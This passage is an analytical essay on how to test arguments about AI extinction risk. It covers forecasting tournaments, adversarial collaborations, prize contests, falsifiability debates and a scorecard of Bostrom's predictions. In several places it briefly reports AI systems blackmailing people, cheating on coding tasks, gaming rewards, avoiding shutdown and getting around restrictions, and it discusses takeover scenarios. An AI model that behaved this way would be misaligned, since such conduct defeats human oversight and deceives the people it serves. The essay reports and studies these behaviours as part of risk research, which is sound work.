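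But the contributors chose their own subjects. Chalmers's paper also discussed consciousness and whether a person could survive being copied into a computer, and several contributors wrote about those topics instead. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, for instance, wrote about the metaphysics of copying minds. In his response, Chalmers concentrated on the commentators who had engaged with his paper in detail. Even with 26 replies, a premise could go without a serious challenge, because nobody was assigned to attack it. The journal also didn't ask contributors for probabilities before and after the exchange, so nobody can say whether it changed anyone's mind. Chalmers had the last word, as authors in such symposia usually do.

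### A tournament with rewards for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to get people to argue with each other directly. The 169 forecasters were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and several other dangers. They forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two, and finally after reading another team's reasons.

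The organisers could not reward anyone in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they rewarded participants for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate and, on the distant questions, for correctly predicting what other forecasters would say. This gives people a reason to take the task seriously, but someone can also do well just by guessing the consensus correctly, even if the consensus is wrong.

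The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. The two groups often agreed about AI developments over the next few years, so it is hard to use their short-range accuracy to decide which group to trust.

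*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives two reasons to side with the superforecasters. First, participants who worried more about AI also gave higher probabilities to seemingly unrelated catastrophes, so some of their worry may be general pessimism. Second, superforecasters who are too optimistic find out when their forecasts fail, but an expert's ordinary work may never correct excessive pessimism.

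Both points have some force. However, superforecasters get their feedback on ordinary events, where the forecast that little will change is usually right. The habit of expecting little change would mislead them if advanced AI turned out to be an exception. Their record is good evidence that they handle ordinary uncertainty well, but much weaker evidence about which group is right about extinction.

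Participants may also have made little effort to persuade each other. One commented on Carlsmith's post that "barely any arguing happened" in their subgroup, and that most superforecasters hadn't looked at the arguments in any depth. If this was common, the tournament is weak evidence about whether the arguments are good, because people who hardly discuss a subject are unlikely to change their minds about it.

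### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

After the tournament, the institute studied why people disagree so much about AI. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views agree on a procedure for finding out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and reported the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. A journal version, *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

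Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. All eleven members of the worried group were experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other effective altruists. The organisers wanted people who disagreed strongly, so the group medians don't represent the opinions of superforecasters or AI experts in general.

The participants read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, while the median worried participant put in 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so they weren't simply talking past each other. Still, their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 barely moved:

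| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the five-point drop exaggerates the effect of the discussion, because three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The organisers also asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's view of the disputed conclusion. Most would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to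 about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute suggests a reason to expect this apparent failure: if a single question could remove much of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The questions that mattered most also differed between the groups. The worried experts would change their minds mainly in response to results in alignment research. The sceptics wanted to see lethal new technologies, or AI systems actually seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress did little to shift either group's views, though people argue about them constantly.

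Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would probably take this as a sign that surprising new information had come out. Participants could also simply be deferring to their peers, in which case the peers' agreement would be much weaker evidence than it appeared.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that people disagreed because they hadn't engaged or hadn't understood each other. Expectations about the years to 2030 didn't explain most of the gap either. They favour explanations that involve the longer run:

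- when AI will far surpass people in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would stay difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Most of the sceptics accepted that powerful AI would arrive this century but didn't think it would soon control the world, so they seem to doubt the takeover step in Bostrom's argument more than the arrival of the machines.

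The groups also viewed history differently. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts thought of how many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worried experts were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in forecasting. That difference matters beyond AI because the case for strong longtermism is also an argument of this kind.

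The gap nearly disappeared when the forecasts covered the next thousand years, with medians of 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. But the organisers had also broadened the outcome to cover a halving of the population and a collapse in well-being, including some cases caused by misuse. So the sceptics might think that extinction will take longer, or that AI will probably cause some lesser disaster, and a single number can't show which.

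The study's definition of existential catastrophe may have widened the original gap. It counted extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Bostrom's definition also covers a permanent loss of humanity's potential in a populous and prosperous world that people no longer control. A sceptic could give a tiny probability in this study and still think that kind of loss fairly likely.

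Small changes of belief are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) reports that about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in one described some change of belief, 24 per cent described none, and 41 per cent gave complicated answers. Some of the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. An adversarial collaboration usually won't produce a winner, but it will probably give its organiser a better list of disagreements.

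### Paying people to change a funder's mind

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its probabilities about AI and offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed its assumptions. It put the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control at 15 per cent if artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human abilities) arrived by 2070. Work that moved this estimate below 7 per cent or above 35 per cent would win a prize. The fund also gave a 20 per cent chance of such AI arriving by 2043, and would award a prize for moving that estimate below 10 per cent or above 45 per cent.

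This was a good design in two ways. Entrants could win by making the fund more worried or less worried, and they knew how much they had to change its view. Work could also win by informing a separate panel of superforecasters, so the fund wasn't the only judge of challenges to its own beliefs. A prize like this still rewards persuasive arguments, which aren't always correct.

Nobody found out how well the prize would have worked, because FTX filed for bankruptcy that autumn, the fund's staff resigned, and a payout became very unlikely. The offer still attracted some serious criticism. LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize*, a list of posts connected with the contest, includes Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which many readers rated highly.

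Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor in 2023, which drew 135 entries and awarded $225,000 to six winners. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists two first prizes of $50,000 each. One went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that long-term interest rates would be higher than they were if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within 30 years, because investors would have less reason to save. The other went to Quintin Pope, who disputed an argument that human evolution shows AI will suddenly outgrow its training.

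David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff each won $37,500. Wheaton argued that AI systems have less than a 1 per cent chance of learning to deceive their developers by default, and Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of a takeover from the record of comparable events. Michael Cohen received $25,000 for an essay on the safety of AI that imitates people, and Alex Bates received the same amount for one on how uncertainty about the inputs affects estimates of risk.

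Open Philanthropy awarded a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the tournament, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the foundation's view of AI. The foundation hadn't funded the tournament, but it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

In the comments under the announcement, readers asked how the contest had changed the judges' own probabilities. Schukraft replied that the foundation had no single view, and that even the judges' views hadn't moved "a ton". He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the foundation, since the judges were looking for challenges. This only partly explains their scepticism, because an essay arguing for a much higher risk would also have been a challenge.

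Another reader, who had already published a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates, couldn't tell which parts of the essay the judges had found convincing. Schukraft warned that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries and that another panel might have chosen differently. An outsider can see that six essays won prizes but can't tell from the prizes which premise each essay weakened or by how much.

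### Which procedure to use

The procedures differ a good deal in what they cost, who controls them and what they are likely to find.

| Procedure | Main cost | Who controlled it | What it finds best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned review | Specialists' time and long delays | The funder whose report was under review | A weak premise within a reviewer's field |
| Journal symposium | About two years between paper and response | A journal, with the last word going to the author | Objections the author would never have asked for |
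| Tournament | Five months with 169 people | Outside researchers | Estimates far from those of careful outsiders |
| Adversarial collaboration | Between 25 and 100 hours per participant | Outside researchers with the funder's money and referrals | Hidden assumptions behind a disagreement |
| Prize contest | $225,000, plus unpaid work on 129 losing entries | The funder whose views were under challenge | Critics nobody knew about |

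Reviews take longer than they seem to. According to a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Open Philanthropy's big investigations generally took more than a year, with a slow round of expert review at the end. Contests look cheap to the funder because people who win nothing do most of the work unpaid.

Nearly all these efforts are weak on independence. The symposium was the most independent but also the least organised. Open Philanthropy paid for the superforecasters' reviews and the adversarial collaboration, chose most of Carlsmith's other reviewers, and judged its own contest. It deserves credit for publishing Thorstad's estimate of one in five million and for rewarding the tournament. But one foundation was involved in so many of these efforts that an evaluator shouldn't treat their results as separate checks.

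Written reviews are probably the best way to expose a flaw. Jones's few paragraphs on growth ratios led Davidson to rely less on one of his arguments. A forecast of 0.38 per cent, even from an excellent forecaster, can't show which premise is false. An evaluator with a modest budget could have somebody without a stake in the conclusion choose specialists, pay each specialist to attack one premise, and publish everything they write. An adversarial collaboration would then be worthwhile for the one or two premises on which the reviewers disagree most.

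## Finding observations that would count for or against

When careful reviewers still disagree about a premise, more reviewing may not help. The evaluator then needs an observation that one side expects more than the other does. The obvious one, whether the catastrophe happens, comes too late. Some critics think no earlier observation would count for or against the arguments, and that this is reason enough to set them aside.

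### The charge of unfalsifiability

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a far more confident relative of Bostrom's argument. They hold that training methods like today's will produce AI systems with preferences very different from ours, and that such systems will kill everyone as a side effect once they are powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". (The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they open by remarking that their critics expect their work to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.)

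Much of Barnett and colleagues' complaint is about how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence. The online appendix to their book lists bad behaviour by AI systems, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic rants, as support for a theory of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and hate, so a theory of "human drives" predicts this behaviour at least as well. This is a good objection because it compares how probable the evidence is under two theories.

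Their other main example works less well. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, since developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. But a poisoner would bring nice-looking cookies too, so the cookies have a likelihood ratio of about 1. The plot is implausible because people's long experience of coworkers makes its starting odds tiny. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent machines, so the two sides are arguing about the starting odds.

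Barnett and colleagues also seem to treat the theory as both untestable and contradicted by the evidence. They say that people rarely if ever catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, although the theory would "most naturally predict" such plots. If it does, it made a testable prediction and did badly. Their fuller complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret the theory whenever new evidence arrives. That would be a fault in how people use the theory, and the remedy is to have them write down their predictions beforehand.

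### Testable against what?

Defenders of the AI argument often reply that a theory can only be tested against a rival. For example, two people might watch a fire spread through a room with a dog in it. One expects the fire to grow and kill the dog, and the other expects it to grow just as fast but somehow spare the dog. They predict the same heat and smoke until the very end, so temperature readings before then can't show who is right, and the optimist's theory is as untestable as the pessimist's. But if a third person expects the fire to go out by itself, the same readings can test that prediction against the pessimist's.

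Theories can differ in how definite their predictions are. Suppose a definite theory gives some result a 90 per cent chance and a vague one gives it 50 per cent. If the result occurs, the odds shift towards the definite theory by a factor of 1.8 (0.9/0.5). If it doesn't, they shift towards the vague theory by a factor of 5 (0.5/0.1). Someone whose theory allows for almost anything therefore deserves little credit when something alarming happens.

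A claim that is hard to check isn't necessarily false. If nobody can test the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, nobody can test its denial either, and the same difficulty can't count against both. One reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues added that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, in which case both sides would expect not to see it today.

Great confidence in a claim that is hard to check should arouse suspicion. If people understand AI well enough to be 99 per cent sure how it will end, it is fair to ask what that understanding implies about next year's systems. Someone who says 10 per cent because nobody understands these systems can be expected to make fewer predictions. The objection that a claim is hard to check therefore applies far more strongly to Yudkowsky and Soares than to Bostrom, whose conclusion was much more cautious and didn't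 require AI systems to be alien.

Optimists should make predictions too. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages, in which systems can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world, which is about where they place Microsoft. People would then have time to notice problems and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that whatever works on weak systems has to work on the first dangerous one on the first try. People can observe whether useful warnings arrive in time and whether fixes made for one generation of systems still work on the next.

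### Numbers that can always grow

Chugg makes a similar charge against the case for strong longtermism in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, an essay about the 2019 version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. In one of the paper's examples, $1 billion of grants lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 per cent. With 10¹⁵ future people, a $10,000 donation then does as much good as saving 100,000 lives. Chugg says nobody could know the 0.001 per cent figure, and that cutting it a hundredfold would still leave AI safety ahead of bednets. (If bednets save a life for every $4,000, AI safety would be about 400 times as effective.) If a critic insists on 10⁻¹⁹ per cent, a longtermist can assume more future people. Chugg attributes a figure of 10⁶⁴ to *Superintelligence*.

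He is right that no data could settle a dispute between someone who says 5 per cent and someone who says 10⁻¹⁹. The 2021 revision seems to strengthen his complaint, since its main population estimate is a billion times larger. But on its lowest estimate, spending on asteroid detection or pandemic preparation does less good than spending on bednets. So a longtermist who commits to a population figure in advance can lose the argument about a particular use of money.

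A commenter on Chugg's essay suggested checking people's records on other questions, because people whose 10 per cent estimates are inaccurate deserve little trust when they put a probability at one in ten billion. Chugg preferred to judge the arguments directly. An evaluator can do both, but a good record with 10 per cent estimates is no evidence that someone can estimate probabilities as small as one in ten billion.

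No observation could refute the moral premise that well-being counts equally whenever it occurs. The same is true of its denial, and of the moral principle that makes bednets worth buying.

### A risk that science might not be able to see

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model would have to contain to inform the argument about AI at all. They take no side on whether the danger is real. They examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They name it after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The hypothesis doesn't imply that anyone will build a machine capable of pursuing a goal to that extreme.

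They explain their method with a rocket. Alice says her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it points at where the Moon is now and the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model for checking Bob's argument can be wrong about many things, but it is useless if its Moon stands still. In the same way, each step of the argument about AI has to appear in any model that people use to check it:

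| Step in the argument | What the model needs | A model that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| People can't fully specify what they value, because ideas like "happiness" are hard to define in physical terms | Human concerns that are made of smaller parts, without ready-made labels | A game with two actions, "help" and "harm" |
| A slightly wrong goal gives a machine reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource | Nearly everything can be altered or taken apart | A virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
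| Enough disruption kills everyone, because people depend on their surroundings | An outcome that represents extinction | A boat-racing game where the worst outcome is a crash |
| A sufficiently powerful machine gets around any restrictions | At least one way around them | A copy of the Earth built in the game Minecraft |

For the last step, Kovarik and colleagues imagine a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could talk a person into acting for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or do something its makers never thought of. A model must allow for at least one of these.

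They add two general conditions. Whoever builds or chooses the model must at least have tried to make it accurate. For a rigorous theoretical result, a team of outstanding experts must also be able to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. Some variants of poker meet this requirement for proof, but the real world meets every requirement except this one. Every feature in the table makes such proofs harder.

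The alternative to theory is experiment, but experiments may require building increasingly powerful AI, which might itself be dangerous. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods". This resembles Weinberg's problem with reactor accidents, except that running the reactors would not have risked killing everyone.

The paper lists necessary conditions for a model and notes that the complexity adds up, which is a reason for pessimism but not proof that a manageable model is impossible. If no simple model can show that the danger is real, none can show that AI is safe either. An evaluator can use the table right away when told that an AI system behaved well, or badly, in a simulation.

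They also suggest splitting the question into parts that simpler models can handle. For example, researchers don't need to simulate humanity to study whether programs can copy themselves past a restriction. But researchers who split the question may miss how the parts interact.

### Testing what should happen on the way

A theory about a distant outcome often implies something about the years before it. William Nordhaus, the economist who built the climate model described earlier, made one of the clearest attempts to use such implications in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He asked whether information technology was about to push economic growth above 20 per cent a year, his definition of a singularity. He built a model and derived his tests from it.

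In the model, the economy produces goods with labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. Everything depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, and better computers eventually make no difference to growth. If it is above 1, production relies more and more on information capital, until almost nothing else matters. Leaving out depreciation, growth then approaches

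growth rate = *h* + *s* × (*Y*/*K*)

where *h* is how fast information technology improves, *s* is the share of output that people invest, *Y* is output and *K* is capital. Output per unit of capital, *Y*/*K*, itself rises at the rate *h*, so growth keeps accelerating. Nordhaus ran a simulation with a fixed labour force, an *h* of 10 per cent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth went off his chart after about 70 years, and it passed 20 per cent a year at around the time that capital's share of income passed 80 per cent.

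The model implies several signs that economists could see decades earlier. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, in *Tracking the economic singularity*, now checks some of them every month:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Unclear | Dropped as too hard to measure |
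| Productivity growth is rising | No, it peaked in the 1950s | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but it would reach 80% only around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No, the ratio has slowly fallen | Dropped because it could go either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but over a century from 80% | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
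| Official statistics are missing a surge in productivity | No | Dropped for now as too hard to measure |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. An earlier draft used falling prices for capital goods and accelerating wages instead of the first and last signs, and those two tests were also negative. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson judged that four of that draft's six predictions had the wrong sign. The Stanford lab has added indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve. In July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence of transformation".

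The lab calls evidence "strong" if an indicator's real figure is at or above the 95th percentile of simulations in which its trend went flat after 2010. This measures how surprising the figure would be if the trend had stopped, but a likelihood ratio also requires an estimate of how probable the figure would be if the hypothesis being tested were true. Both strong ratings went to series that have simply continued an old upward trend, which ordinary computerisation would also predict. Haver Analytics, a supplier of economic data, looked at labour's share of income up to early 2026 and found that the big AI-driven fall many people expect "hasn't happened yet".

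People can disagree even about a simple sign like productivity. In February 2026, Ma's *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* reported that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson saw a liftoff after productivity growth doubled in 2025. Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford lab that reported no break in July. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* uses output to tell a real boom from a false one. In the late 1990s, output growth rose from its usual 3 per cent a year to about 5. After the 2009 crisis, productivity rose because firms used less labour while output grew modestly, and CSIS thinks the recent figures look more like this second case. An evaluator should therefore watch productivity alongside output growth, which the Stanford lab rates as neutral.

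The dropped test, which used the ratio of capital to output, is the most instructive. Nordhaus took a rising ratio as a sign of the singularity. The Stanford lab agrees that capital might pile up at first, but expects each unit of it to produce increasingly more later, which would make the ratio fall. If a theory is compatible with either result, measuring the ratio doesn't test it.

These results should lower an evaluator's confidence in a gradual economic singularity soon, but they have little bearing on Bostrom's argument. Suppose flat productivity growth is 25 per cent likely if a gradual singularity is 30 years away and 75 per cent likely otherwise. Observing flat growth then cuts the odds of the gradual singularity to a third of their previous value. If machines instead start improving themselves very quickly once they cross some threshold, the economic statistics could look ordinary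 until shortly before, so flat growth would leave the odds of that scenario close to unchanged. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?* complained that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with very strong built-in assumptions.

One claim of strong longtermism, that people can predictably improve the far future, can also be checked against history. Historians could list people who tried, a century or two ago, to benefit distant generations, and see how many had the effect they intended. They would need to choose the names without looking at the results, because people tend to remember the successes. If almost everyone failed, the claim would become less plausible for reforms and institutions. It would be hardly less plausible for efforts to prevent extinction, because those have to work only while the danger lasts.

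### Finding cruxes with conditional forecasts

Most premises come without equations, so the Forecasting Research Institute asks people what would change their minds. A conditional forecast is an estimate of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. Suppose the possible crux is whether developers will have to disable an AI system that has started seizing resources. A forecaster gives this a 30 per cent chance. She puts the probability of an eventual catastrophe at 24 per cent if it happens and 4 per cent if it doesn't. Her overall figure should then be

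0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 7.2% + 2.8% = 10%

A "yes" would raise her estimate by 14 points, to 24 per cent, and a "no" would lower it by 6 points, to 4 per cent. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes must cancel out (0.3 × 14 and 0.7 × 6 are both 4.2), because someone who expects to be more worried on average after hearing the answer ought to be more worried already. This rule is a useful check on people who say a disaster would prove them right but its absence would mean nothing.

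Dramatic events often make poor cruxes. An event with a 1 per cent chance of happening might raise the same forecaster's estimate from 10 to 60 per cent if it occurred. But she will almost certainly learn that it didn't happen, and her estimate will then fall by only about half a percentage point.

The institute calls the size of the update a forecaster should expect from an answer its value of information. To make this easier to interpret, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, express it as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. One simple way to score the example is to square each move and take the average:

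- the crux: 0.3 × 14² + 0.7 × 6² = 84
- certain knowledge: 0.1 × 90² + 0.9 × 10² = 900

The crux is then worth about 9 per cent of the maximum. Averaging the distances instead of their squares would give 47 per cent, so these percentages are only useful for comparing cruxes scored the same way.

Real cruxes are usually less informative than an ideal one would be. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their estimates of AI risk, and turned the responses into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how much answers to these questions would change their estimates of the chance that AI would reduce humanity to under 5,000 people by 2100. The best question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffective response, scored 6.3 per cent of the maximum. The best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting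 websites scored under 0.3 per cent. Among questions due to be resolved by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative.

Forecasting websites aren't trying to find cruxes, so their questions were easy to beat. The eight forecasters also had to make difficult judgements very quickly, and they were only predicting how they would update, which nobody can check until the answers start to arrive in 2030. Still, precise wording is a big improvement on talk of "warning signs". In one question, a power grab by an AI counts only if developers have to try to disable the system at a cost of more than $5 million. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the public can forecast four of the most informative questions, along with the probability of catastrophe given each answer.

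A crux that is informative for one person may not settle a dispute. The institute therefore also measures the value of discrimination, which is how much an answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. Suppose a sceptic gives the crux in the example a 5 per cent chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent if it happens and 0.1 per cent if it doesn't. The sceptic's overall forecast is then about 0.2 per cent, which is 9.8 points below the other forecaster's. A "no" would shrink that gap to 3.9 points, while a "yes" would widen it to 22, even though the sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* explains that a "no" would also have narrowed the gap in the 2023 collaboration, because the worried group would have become less worried if years went by without a demonstration of dangerous abilities.

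Conditional forecasts can also mislead because, as *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out, people who disagree often divide up the problem differently. One person's crux may be a question the other would never ask. It can help to borrow an opponent's whole list of steps and fill in one's own probabilities.

The other mistake is to read a conditional forecast as a claim about cause and effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Covid deaths with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying, so a forecaster could expect more deaths with a mandate while believing that masks save lives. Strict AI laws might likewise be associated with a higher risk of catastrophe because alarming accidents lead to both. To find out what a law would do, the organiser should ask forecasters to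 imagine that it takes effect immediately, with everything else unchanged.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

The 2022 tournament rewarded forecasters of distant events partly for how well they predicted one another's answers. Karger and colleagues had proposed a method of this kind, reciprocal scoring, for questions that nobody can check in time. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, splits them into two separate groups, and asks each person to predict the median forecast of the other group. Closer predictions earn larger prizes.

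Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other may not produce honest answers. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, since anyone who deviates loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the work, and expect hard work to lead everyone to the same number, their best strategy is to do the work too.

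Private information is another problem, because a forecaster who has read an obscure article might ignore it if the other group won't know about it. Large groups reduce this problem. If each of 50 people independently has a 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with checkable answers. They randomly assigned people to be scored against other people's forecasts, against the real outcome, or not at all. The two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unscored group. The researchers then had superforecasters use the method to rank 13 American policies by their effect on Covid deaths, and the forecasts converged on recommendations that the researchers consider sensible in hindsight. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*,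 Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using similar scores to judge how informative questions are and how good explanations are.

As in the tournament, people can still win by matching a wrong consensus. If all good forecasters underestimate unprecedented events, a test on short-range questions probably won't reveal this.

Bets have a different problem, since a person who wins a bet on human extinction can't collect. Two readers of the essay by Barnett and colleagues discussed avoiding this by paying the worried person first. The sceptic would hand over $1,000 in 2026, and the worried person would repay a larger sum around 2035 if the world was still there. The sceptic wanted three times the money back, adjusted for inflation. But that price came mostly from expected stock market returns and a 25 per cent chance that the worried person would default for ordinary reasons. The sceptic put the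 chance of extinction this century at well under 1 per cent, so the terms revealed very little about that chance.

### A checklist for a useful test

Before the result arrives, an evaluator should be able to answer these questions:

1. Which premise does the test address, and what is the rival claim?
2. How probable is each possible result if the premise is true, and how probable if it is false? If the numbers are the same, the test is useless.
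3. Would the opposite result move the evaluator the other way, and do the expected moves cancel out?
4. Has someone who holds the rival claim agreed to the probabilities, or at least written down their own?
5. Is there a date, a threshold and a person who decides whether the result has met it?
6. Will the answer come early enough to change a decision, and can anyone get it without creating the danger in question?

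## Updating on predictions that have come due

Some of what Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) can now be checked against what happened. The book is hard to score, though, because he attached few probabilities to his claims and often described what might happen without predicting that it would. Readers looking for either hits or misses will find them.

Starting from Bostrom's own wording helps. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) summarizes his book in 14 points, one of which is that the default outcome is very likely doom. Bostrom had called catastrophe a plausible default outcome, a much weaker claim. The article also takes "orthogonal" goals to mean goals at odds with ours, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't claim that.

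Quillette also counts two of Bostrom's categories as milestones that OpenAI has passed. It calls ChatGPT an "oracle" for answering questions and custom versions "genies" because they can take actions. But people who thought AI was harmless also expected programs that answer questions, so the arrival of ChatGPT has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for anything the two sides dispute.

### A scorecard for *Superintelligence*

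These are claims that Bostrom made or clearly implied. "Borne out" means only that events so far fit the claim.

| Bostrom's claim | What has happened by late 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| AI software is a likelier first route to superintelligence than copying a brain or enhancing people | Language models lead, and nobody had to copy a brain to build them | Borne out so far |
| Human-level AI might come much sooner or much later than mid-century | Progress has beaten many forecasts, but people dispute what counts as human level | Undecided |
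| Human-level AI will attract more money and attention | Both arrived early | Borne out |
| A human-level AI could improve quickly by reading the internet | Developers trained much weaker systems on that text | Contradicted |
| Superintelligence will probably follow human-level AI within minutes to years | Nobody agrees on whether the clock has started | Undecided |
| Programmers will find a simple goal easier to write than human values | Developers train systems on human writing and feedback | Contradicted for current methods |
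| A system could understand what people want and do something else | Models have done this in experiments | Borne out on a small scale |
| Tests before release could look better and better | Developers and outside testers keep reporting bad behaviour | Contradicted so far |
| A weak system might behave well only because that serves its goal | An OpenAI model was far more honest when it believed honesty earned reward | Partly borne out |
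| A strong enough system might then turn on its makers | Nothing of the kind has happened, perhaps because no system is strong enough | Undecided |

Bostrom deserves modest credit for the prediction in the first row, because specialists disagreed about it. In his poll with Müller, 46 per cent of attendees at conferences on artificial general intelligence picked brain emulation as one of the approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI. None of the most-cited AI authors did, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. But he did not foresee the kind of software that has done so well, and the paper that introduced ChatGPT's architecture appeared three years after his book.

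Bostrom gets little credit or blame for dates, because he wanted people to spread their probability over a wide range of years, and a forecast that wide can hardly fail. Asked in 2014 how long people had before a machine became superintelligent, he answered "Nobody knows" (Oxford Martin School, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*). Al-Sibai (2025) reports in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* that by 2025 Bostrom was "quite impressed by the speed" of recent progress.

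His claim about what happens after human level was bolder, and a reader found a weak point in it almost at once. He expected a fast jump partly because a new human-level system could become much more capable by reading the whole internet or running on far more hardware. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, asked why such a system wouldn't have already read most of the internet on its way to human level. That is what happened with language models, and developers also bought enormous amounts of hardware without waiting for human-level AI. These one-off gains can't produce a sudden jump later if developers have already used them up.

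Bostrom's main reason still stands, though. He expected growth to speed up after a "crossover", the point at which a system's own work drives most of its improvement. Grace used Google to illustrate why the feedback is weak until the tool does a large share of the work. If Google's staff spend 0.5 per cent of their hours on searches, making search 10 per cent faster saves them 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement comes hardly any sooner. The United Nations panel's figure of 75 per cent of new code suggests that AI companies are much closer to the crossover than Google was in 2014. But writing code is only part of the work, so the row stays undecided.

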